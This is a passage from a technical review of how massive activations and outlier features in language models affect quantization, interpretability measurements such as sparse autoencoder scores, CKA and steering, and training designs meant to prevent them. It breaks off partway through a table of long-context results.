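This pattern is consistent with massive activations causing most of the degradation in the Llama and Mistral models. Giving each token its own quantization constant confines the damage to the spike token's row, and quantization then barely degrades these models. SmoothQuant, which is designed for outlier dimensions, makes them worse. In OPT-6.7B, SmoothQuant eliminates the degradation, while separate constants for each token help less.

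Training the prefix also improves the model's predictions, separately from any effect on rounding. With a prefix and one constant per token, the 8-bit Llama-2-7B reaches a perplexity of 5.37, which is better than that of the unrounded model.

In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the search for prefix tokens with a count. They flag a token if its largest value is more than 64 times that of the median token, count how many such tokens a text usually contains, and put the most common ones in the prefix. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix is a full stop, a line break and the start-of-text marker. Finding it takes 12 seconds, whereas they say earlier prefix searches could take 12 hours for Llama-3-8B. The method works because only the first full stop or line break spikes in this model, so when the prefix already contains one, the next full stop in the text does not spike.

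In one measurement of the second layer of Llama-2-7B, two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the 4-bit rounding error when each token had its own quantization constant.

| Method | Largest input to $W_{\text{down}}$ | Error in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | over 1,500 | 54.63 |
| Hadamard rotation | about 15 | 7.88 |
| PrefixQuant (rotation and prefix) | about 0.07 | 0.04 |

The spikes still exist, but they are now in the stored prefix, which remains in full precision.

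PrefixQuant needs rotation because a prefix doesn't address outlier dimensions at ordinary tokens. In Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights, activations, keys and values, plain rounding gave a perplexity of 1,282. Rotation lowered it to 25.0, a search for better clipping limits to 11.7, and the prefix to 7.53. Fine-tuning brought it to 7.23, compared with 6.14 for the 16-bit model.

The full PrefixQuant method also helped Llama-3-70B, the model that QuaRot had damaged most. The model's perplexity was 4.16, compared with 6.82 in the PrefixQuant team's own run of QuaRot, but this was still far above the 16-bit model's 2.85. Spike tokens may therefore explain part of QuaRot's failure on Llama-3-70B, although fine-tuning also contributed to the improvement.

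A prefix chosen for one model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen-2 models. A prefix of common tokens might work less well in Falcon-7B and some Gemma 3 models, where massive activations also occur on meaningful words.

### Four-bit formats and training

Recent hardware limits the damage from an outlier by sharing each scaling constant among fewer values. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit floating-point formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scaling constant. MXFP4 uses one constant for each block of 32 values, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses a more precise 8-bit constant for each block of 16 values, plus one constant for the whole tensor.

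In NVFP4, a value of 60 sets its block's constant to 10, so the smallest nonzero magnitude in the block is 5 and magnitudes below 2.5 become 0. If the other 15 values are Gaussian with variance 1, nearly all of them become 0, but the remaining 4,080 values of a 4,096-wide vector are in other blocks. In MXFP4, the constant has to be 16 to avoid clipping the 60, which is rounded to 64. Magnitudes below 4 become 0, and the block contains 31 other values instead of 15.

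Very large values can also affect other blocks in NVFP4. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that the 8-bit block scales have a limited range, which restricts how much they can differ within one tensor.

NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, trained a 12-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Mamba layers on 10 trillion tokens, using NVFP4 for most matrix multiplications. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell. It did somewhat worse on coding tests, which NVIDIA suspects is due to noise.

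NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe keeps 16% of the linear layers in 16 bits, mostly near the end of the network, because training diverged when all of them were in 4 bits. It also applies Hadamard rotations in blocks of 16, but only when computing the gradients of the weights.

Some of these choices mattered only at large scale. In smaller models, neither the size of the Hadamard matrix nor the use of random signs made a measurable difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a size of 4 was worse than 16, and random signs helped in long training runs. NVIDIA believes matrix size mattered in the larger model partly because larger models have more outliers, but it did not measure this, and the larger model also trained on more tokens.

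Outliers still reduce accuracy in NVFP4 training, but only slightly, whereas they once made models unusable. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked them throughout training. Early on, large values move between dimensions, but later they settle in a few fixed ones, which the team calls "hot channels". These channels tend to be strongest in the last few layers, which is consistent with NVIDIA's decision to keep those layers in higher precision.

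Dong and colleagues periodically identify the hot channels and add back part of what rounding removes from them. They also keep the most sensitive operations in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, the two changes together reduced the loss gap relative to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to outliers.

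That model still had spikes within individual 16 × 16 blocks, even though it used linear attention, which has no softmax. Its kurtosis over whole tensors was lower than that of a comparable Qwen3 model, so a measurement over a whole tensor can miss outliers that matter to a format with small blocks.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

Newer models tolerate quantization better than older ones when each token has its own scaling constant, but worse when each tensor has one fixed constant. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the Llama models generally had milder outliers than OPT and BLOOM. In measurements by Son and colleagues, 8-bit quantization with per-token constants raised perplexity by at most about 1.5% for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with about 3% for OPT-6.7B. With one fixed constant per tensor, the newer models did worse than OPT-6.7B, and their performance collapsed.

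In QuaRot's 4-bit results, Llama 3 degrades much more than Llama 2, which suggests that newer models are more sensitive to quantization. Longer training is one possible reason. Chavan and colleagues found that outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image encoders, each trained more extensively than the last. However, these models also differ in their data and training methods, and they process images, so the comparison is only suggestive for language models. The public results do not support a general claim that newer models are easier to quantize.

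### Checking whether a recipe transfers

The most direct check is to record the largest value at the input to every matrix multiplication in the target model. Dividing that value by 127 for 8-bit integers, or by 7 for 4-bit integers, gives the step size, which engineers can compare with the typical values at the same input. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* recommends a related measure, the largest magnitude in a token's vector divided by the median magnitude. The check has to cover every layer, because a single early feed-forward block can contain values above 1,500 while most others look normal. For NVFP4, the relevant maximum is the largest value in each block of 16.

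Kurtosis is another useful check, but its definition varies. The same paper first computes each dimension's root mean square over all tokens, so the minimum kurtosis is 1, when all dimensions are equal. Dong and colleagues subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0. Averaging over tokens can also hide which kind of outlier is present. A dimension that has the value 2,557 at one token out of 2,048 and 0 elsewhere has the same root mean square as one that has 56.5 at every token. The first needs a prefix or separate constants per token, and the second needs smoothing or rotation.

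Low kurtosis does not guarantee that a quantized model will be accurate. In SpinQuant's tests, a random rotation reduced the kurtosis of Llama-2-7B's activations from over 200 in many layers to about 3 in all of them. Yet the 4-bit model's accuracy varied by up to 13 points between random rotations.

Engineers should examine the first token separately and compare each token's largest value with the median token's. They should also choose static constants using the same opening marker and prefix they use when running the model. Gemma-7B, for example, has massive activations only when the text starts with the opening marker, so static constants chosen without it would be far too small for the first token in normal use.

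None of these measurements can replace a test at the target size. A recipe that worked on one generation of models can fail on the next at the same size, as happened with Llama-3-70B. Tests on small models can also make quantization look more harmful than it is at larger sizes. In one experiment, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of an ordinary 125-million-parameter model from 16.00 to 63.4, though much larger models can tolerate it.

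Tests of a quantized model should include difficult tasks as well as perplexity. With PrefixQuant at 4 bits, Llama-3-8B lost only 1.4 points on average across five common-sense tests, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 62.1% to 56.0%. With QuaRot, the MMLU score fell to 34.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

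## What extreme values do to interpretability methods, 2021 to 2026

Many interpretability methods sum squared values over all the tokens in a text, so one spike token can outweigh a thousand ordinary ones. Quantization has a related weakness, since it fails when one value sets the scale for many others. Rogue dimensions had already distorted cosine similarity in 2021. Extreme values also distort autoencoder scores, principal components, steering, ablation tests and attention maps.

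### Reconstruction scores

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. For a residual stream vector $x$, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x=b+Dz.$$

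TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar x\|^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average vector and the sums run over tokens.

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, 999 tokens have vectors of length 10 and one spike token has a vector of length 2,500. The squared lengths add up to 99,900 + 6,250,000, so the spike token holds 98.4% of the total. An autoencoder that reproduces the spike and outputs nothing for the other 999 tokens explains about 98.4% of the total squared length. If it also captures 60% of the ordinary tokens' share, its score rises to 99.4%. Raising that 60% to 80% halves the error on the ordinary tokens but adds only 0.3 points, for a score of 99.7%. Subtracting the average vector first barely changes these figures,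 because the spike adds only 2,500/1,000 = 2.5 to the average's length.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in the middle layers of models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which the vectors vary most. If $w_1$ is that share, the score splits into

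$$\mathrm{FVU}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The autoencoders reproduce the first component almost perfectly, so the reported error understates the error on the remaining components by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, nearly 900 times the reported error.

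An autoencoder can reconstruct the spike token with low relative error and still harm the model's predictions. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that first-token vectors are typically more than ten times as long as others and have an unusually low error relative to their size. Yet in layers with these long vectors, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions at the first token much more than at later ones. One possible reason is that a small relative error is still large in absolute terms. If ordinary vectors have length 10 and the spike vector has length 2,500, a 10% error in the spike vector has length 250, which is 25 times the length of an ordinary vector. This error may remain after the model cancels the spike in its last layers.

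### Important features that do not recur

Researchers often rank features by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained each autoencoder several times with different random seeds and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

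The cause is that an autoencoder can build one dominant direction in many ways. Let $v$ be that direction, $u$ any perpendicular direction, and $\theta$ an angle. Two features

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u \qquad\text{give}\qquad a\,v=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-).$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so another run can use a different $u$ and do equally well. Removing both features leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one leaves $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, or about $8.3a^2$ at 80 degrees. Each feature therefore looks vital when removed alone, because its partner remains. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the first component reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

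Delisle and Tan correct this with a "bypass", which subtracts the first component from every vector before training and adds it back to the autoencoder's output. In the models where important features had recurred less often than others, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, leaving features aligned with the component out of the ranking worked about as well and excluded at most 4% of the features.

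The correction also helped edit a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan adjusted five highly ranked features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0% with the original ranking, 31.9% with the filtered one and 37.5% with the bypass. Other benefits were less consistent. Written descriptions of the top features predicted their activity better after the bypass in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

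*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) proposes a different correction, which is to have the encoder score by cosine similarity instead of dot product. Dot products grow with a vector's length, so features in an ordinary encoder can respond to length as well as direction. Cosine similarity removes the dependence on length, and in Qwen3-8B it made single features better at classification.

### How published autoencoders treat the first token

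Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) leaves out start, end and padding tokens and divides all vectors by one constant so that their average squared length is 1. Dividing by a constant makes layers easier to compare but can't reduce a spike relative to its neighbours, so the protection against spikes comes from dropping the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders center and rescale each vector separately. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filters out vectors of extreme length, which are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and often belong to the first token.

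Delisle and Tan tested these suites and three others. The last column divides the error outside the first component by the total error, so a value of 1 means that the first component does not distort the reported score.

| Autoencoders | Treatment of long vectors | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | start, end and padding tokens dropped | 1.05 |
| Llama Scope | start, end and padding tokens dropped | 1.02 |
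| OpenAI, GPT-2 | each vector centered and rescaled | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | start, end and padding tokens dropped | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M | all tokens kept | 1.49 |
| Qwen-Scope | extreme vectors dropped in training, all tokens kept in this test | 98.8 |

The Qwen team did not publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. The effect on the ordinary score depended on the layer. In layer 7, one Qwen-Scope autoencoder did worse than predicting the average vector when tested on all tokens, but explained 76% of the variance once the extreme ones were removed. In layer 18, the same filter lowered the explained variance from 77% to 67%. Two autoencoders' scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed on the same kinds of tokens.

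The ratio also depends on text length, because a spike at the start has more weight in a short text. For the Pythia-160M autoencoder, it was 8.1 with texts of 128 tokens, 3.0 with 512 and 1.5 with 2,049.

Massive activations can also make autoencoders look much worse than they are. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes autoencoders for Qwen3-8B that reconstruct these activations poorly. In layers 6 to 15, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error, so the paper's score excludes those tokens.

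### Principal components and comparisons between layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a long first-token vector forces any text's hidden state to look low-dimensional. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the total for the other tokens, and $\theta_i$ the angle between token $i$ and the first token. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction gives

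$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R, \qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length along any one direction. With $c=M/R$, that direction's share of the whole, $p_1$, is at least $p=(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. They measure how evenly the squared length is spread over directions by its entropy, $H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$. When $p$ is close to 1, as it is with a massive activation,

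$$H\le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1),$$

where $r$ is the number of directions in use.

In the 1,000-token example, $c$ is 62.6. Even if the ordinary vectors are perpendicular to the spike, $p$ is 0.984 and the entropy can't exceed 0.19, compared with a maximum of 6.9 for 1,000 equally used directions. Deleting the spike token removes this limit without changing any other vector. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has compressed its representation of the other 999 tokens.

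Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, although they tested the largest ones on a single maths problem. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks. When they removed the first feed-forward block's output at the first token of Llama-3-8B, the normalized entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sinks also disappeared, but in some other models they persisted after the entropy had recovered. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is already long at the start, and the imbalance arises because the other vectors shrink.

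They also connect the low entropy to middle layers doing best on tasks such as classification and retrieval, where performance peaks between 25% and 75% of a model's depth. The theorem holds whatever the other vectors contain, so it doesn't establish that connection.

Massive activations grow and then shrink across layers, which can make a model seem to process text in distinct stages. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalization. A researcher could mistake these changes for a reorganization of all the token representations when much of the difference comes from a few tokens.

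Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of similarity between layers, has the same weakness. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centered vectors of the same tokens in two layers, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose we compare two layers of width 4,096 on 100 texts like the one in the example. The ordinary vectors in the two layers are random and unrelated, but in each layer all the spike tokens point the same way. CKA is then above 0.99, and without the spike tokens it is about 0.04.

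Studies of image networks found this effect before massive activations had a name. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses CKA to compare layers and finds large blocks of layers that seem alike. Removing the first principal component nearly eliminates these blocks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces them entirely to a few inputs with very large activations. Spike tokens should affect CKA the same way in language models, so it makes sense to compute CKA with and without them.

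Timkey and van Schijndel recommended standardizing each hidden dimension to correct for rogue dimensions, but this works less well for massive activations. If a dimension has a value of 2,500 at one token and about 1 at the other 999, its standard deviation is about 79. After standardization, the large value is 31.6 and the ordinary values differ from each other by only a few hundredths, so one token still accounts for almost all of the dimension's variation. Dropping that token before standardizing avoids this.

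### Steering strength

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, for example one that represents Paris. The result depends on how long the added vector is compared with the vectors already there. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that residual stream vectors get longer in larger models, so the same raw strength can be overwhelming in one model and negligible in another. It sets the strength as a fraction $c$ of the typical length instead:

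$$h' = h+c\,\|h\|\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is the steering direction with length 1.

Spike tokens make the typical length of a token's vector hard to define. In the 1,000-token example, the median length is 10, the mean is 12.5 and the root mean square is 80. In a 20-token prompt with one spike, the mean is about 135, so a steering vector set to half the mean length would be nearly seven times as long as an ordinary token's vector.

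*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar miscalibration in a Qwen model. The average length of the activation vectors was 1,577 over the prompt tokens but only about 840 over the generated ones. Based on the prompt average, a steering vector of length 1,000 should have made the activation vectors about 1.18 times as long, but it made them 1.57 times as long. Long first-token vectors would produce such a gap between the averages, but so could other differences between prompts and completions.

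A common solution is to use the length of each token's own activation vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for every vector-adding method it compares. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), which studies steering by rotation, also recommends preserving each token's length rather than giving all tokens the same one. It finds that the first token's length is distributed differently from other tokens' in Llama and Qwen models.

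This protects ordinary tokens, but it may disturb the sink. The spike token receives a vector of length 1,250, half its own length, which turns it by about 27 degrees if the steering direction is perpendicular. Heads that detect the spike by its direction might then attend to it less. Steering only the ordinary tokens would be safer.

### Zero ablation and the choice of mean

Zeroing massive activations ruins the performance of many models, while replacing them with their averages is usually harmless. Zero ablation can therefore make a constant look as if it carries important information. Mean ablation is the usual correction, but its result depends on which tokens the mean includes.

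Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coefficient along the first component with the mean over all tokens and, separately, with the mean over tokens at the same position. The table gives the loss for each replacement.

| Model | Unchanged | Mean over all tokens | Mean at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |
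| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Replacing the spike with the mean over all tokens does great damage because that mean is close to zero compared with the spike. In the 1,000-token example, it replaces 2,500 with 2.5. The position mean works in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, where the spike is nearly always at the start. In Pythia and Qwen, long vectors also occur at other positions, which vary from text to text, so a position mean averages spikes with ordinary tokens.

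Mean ablation did not fix the ranking of autoencoder features either. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred across runs with zero ablation and 4% with mean ablation. Replacing only nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same feature raised the share to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In another GPT-2 experiment, ignoring the loss at the first position raised the share from 5.5% to 70%. Many of the features had ranked highly because removing them worsened the prediction at that position.

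### Attention maps

An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply. In the earlier made-up example of an idle head, the first token got 95% of the attention but contributed only about half as much to the output as the second token, which got 2%. The usual correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, $A_{ts}\|v_s\|$. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this reasoning to separate sinks that affect later tokens from those that hardly affect them.

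In models that process both images and text, a token's share of attention can be much larger than its contribution to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, sinks within the image take 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Dropping these sinks did not change any of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on a visual search test.

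Deleting every sink would still be a mistake, because Gemma-4 depends on the image sinks in some of its layers. These layers can attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the sink at the start of the text. Their image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and resemble the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers.

### Do these failures grow with model size?

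If outliers made interpretability methods fail on large models, a given method should perform worse on larger models in the same family. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder experiments allow this comparison in three families. Error ratios were not available for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | Variance along first component | Error outside it ÷ total error | Top 50 features shared | All features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
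| Pythia-70M | 82% | 5.5 | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 14.5 | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 26.4 | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 22.2 | 4.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 4.5 | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 3.3 | 92.0% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 30.6 | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | | | 38% | 56% |

In Pythia, the problem grows quickly between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then levels off. The larger Gemma 2 model is slightly less affected than the smaller one, and the two Llama models have about the same share of recurring top features. The smallest GPT-2 has an error ratio of 31.7, higher than any Pythia model's. A researcher is therefore more likely to encounter the problem by moving from Gemma to Qwen than by moving to a larger model in the same family.

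In Pythia, the variance that the autoencoders miss outside the first component does rise steadily with model size, from 11% at 70 million parameters to 28% at 6.9 billion. Massive activations explain little of this increase, because the bypass lowers the error by less than 2% at every size. All the autoencoders used 64 active features per token and trained on the same number of tokens, which may be too few for the larger models.

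Raw steering strengths also transfer poorly to larger models, but this is because vectors in general get longer, not necessarily because of outliers. The low entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe already appears at 410 million parameters. These results give little support to the idea that outliers suddenly appear above some model size and cause interpretability methods to fail.

### How far masking goes

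There is a good case that extreme values are only a nuisance, because they are nearly constant, are easy to find by their length, and carry little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Removing the first component from the residual stream changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all eight models. Classifiers that used 20 autoencoder features also did about as well with the bypass as without it. The distortions mainly affect overall scores and the top of importance rankings, so many practical uses may not need a correction.

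However, masking the first token is enough only in some models. The table shows the share of variance along the first component before and after removing that token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens lowers the share to 14.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first token works only if the input starts with the usual beginning-of-sequence token. Otherwise, the share is still 91% after the first token is removed. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that last for 2 to 22 layers, so a mask chosen in one layer may miss a sink in another. Choosing which tokens to mask separately in each layer, using a cutoff on activation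 norm, is more reliable than masking a fixed position.

Masking the longest vectors is also safer for analyzing a model than for changing it. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder without these vectors, then inserted its reconstructions at every token. The loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on all tokens. The first autoencoder had never learned to reproduce the spikes that the model depends on. Leaving the original vectors in place at the spike tokens should avoid this problem.

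## Training models without outliers, 2024 to 2026

Rounding and interpretability methods both need workarounds for the extreme values in trained models. From 2024 onward, several teams tried to prevent these values from forming by changing the transformer block, the optimizer, the attention function or the training loss.

### A block without normalization layers

Switching to a different normalization layer does not prevent outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tried LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version without learned gains, and outliers developed with all three. They then removed the normalization layers and made up for the loss with three changes, which together form the Outlier Protected (OP) block:

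1. Each block's output is multiplied by a constant below 1 before it enters the residual stream. The constant is smaller in deeper models.
2. Each attention head normalizes its queries and keys. Without such a limit, attention can collapse onto single tokens and make training unstable.
3. An optional constant rescales the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function.

At 1.2 billion parameters, OP and pre-norm models reached the same perplexity, 13.9. At 7 billion parameters their losses also matched, but the pre-norm model's average kurtosis across layers rose above 600, while the OP model's peak stayed below 10. This version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens.

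He and colleagues connect outliers to how similar the tokens' vectors are. Let $X$ hold $n$ tokens with $d$ hidden dimensions, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{t,s}(XX^{\top})_{ts}^2 .$$

The second term on the left can't be negative, so the right side is an upper limit on kurtosis. This limit rises as the tokens become more alike. If all vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the limit is about $dc^2$. At a width of $d$ = 2,048, that is about 1,311 for a similarity of 0.8 and 20 for a similarity of 0.1.

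Similar tokens therefore make large outlier dimensions possible but don't always produce them. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, tokens were most similar in the layer with the highest kurtosis, which was above 1,000.

### Less adaptive optimizers

Raising $\epsilon$, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's step, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ makes Adam less adaptive by shrinking the steps for weights with very small gradients. At 7 billion parameters, this change kept the peak kurtosis of an ordinary pre-norm model below 10, but the model learned much more slowly. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, and in some smaller models they did so without slowing training.

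SOAP, a newer optimizer, runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It derives its rotations from the gradients and updates them during training, whereas OrthoAdam uses fixed random rotations. The table shows perplexity before and after W8A8 rounding for models with 125 million parameters. The gated attention is the 2023 design by Bondarenko and colleagues.

| Training settings | Pre-norm | Gated attention | OP block |
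|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default | 16.00 → 63.4 | 15.63 → 16.2 | 15.64 → 16.01 |
| AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 15.40 → 59.0 | 14.99 → 17.04 | 14.96 → 15.60 |
| The same, with larger $\epsilon$ | 15.19 → 216.2 | 14.78 → 15.54 | 14.89 → 15.62 |
| SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 14.80 → 16.43 | 14.65 → 15.64 | 14.71 → 14.87 |

Training with SOAP kept rounding from ruining the pre-norm model, and also improved the model before rounding. The model that performed best after rounding used both SOAP and the OP block. In the pre-norm model, a larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but rounding damaged the model more, so a small reduction in kurtosis does not guarantee a better quantized model.

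### An extra term in the softmax

Other changes give attention heads an easier way to do nothing. One is softmax-1, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace its added 1 with a learned term:

$$A_{ts}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{e^{b}+\sum_r e^{z_{tr}}}.$$

Here $z_{ts}$ is the score between tokens $t$ and $s$, and $b$ is a learned number for each head. Setting $b=0$ gives softmax-1.

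The learned term makes it easier to turn a head off because it acts as a threshold for attending to any token. Suppose 2,048 tokens all score 0. Under softmax-1, they together receive 99.95% of the attention, and the head would have to lower every score to about −10.6 to reduce their share to 5%. With a learned term of $b=10.6$, their share is 5% when they all score 0, and a single token needs a score of about 10.6 to get half of the attention.

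According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, so it needs only 2,304 of these numbers among its 117 billion parameters. In alternate layers, tokens can attend only within a window of 128 tokens. The first token of a long text soon falls outside that window and can't serve as the sink, but the learned term is always available.

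Clipped softmax, the other 2023 proposal, worked in BERT but not in OPT. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) confirms that the original version does not suit models that predict the next token, and offers a revised version that does.

### Gates after attention

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates in much larger models than those of 2023. They compared five positions for the gate in the attention block. It worked best after each head has averaged the value vectors and before $W_O$ combines the heads. As in the 2023 design, the gate depends on the current token.

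The main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The third column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Largest activation | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 5.761 | 94 | 4.8% |
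| One per head | 5.792 | 98 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 286 | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 5.820 | 125 | 29.7% |
| Learned constant, the same for every token | 5.917 | 471 | 36.4% |
| Per coordinate, but never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 892 | 45.1% |

One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 50 million to 400 million parameters to the ungated model lowered its perplexity to 5.953 at best. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left much of the attention sink, consistent with later ablations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

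Removing sinks explains only part of the lower perplexity. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are consecutive linear steps, so together they are equivalent to a single low-rank matrix. A gate between them adds a nonlinear step, which lets the block compute functions that a single matrix can't. The gate that never falls below 0.5 is still nonlinear but can't turn a head off. It achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity while leaving the sinks nearly intact.

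Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, raising the learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 made ordinary training diverge, while the gated model trained successfully and reached a slightly lower perplexity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. In a related run, normalizing each block's output also prevented divergence at the higher rate, which fits this explanation.

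The models differed most on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues took 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' maximum text length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes position. The table gives scores on RULER, a test of long-context abilities.

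| Model | 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 128,000 tokens, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
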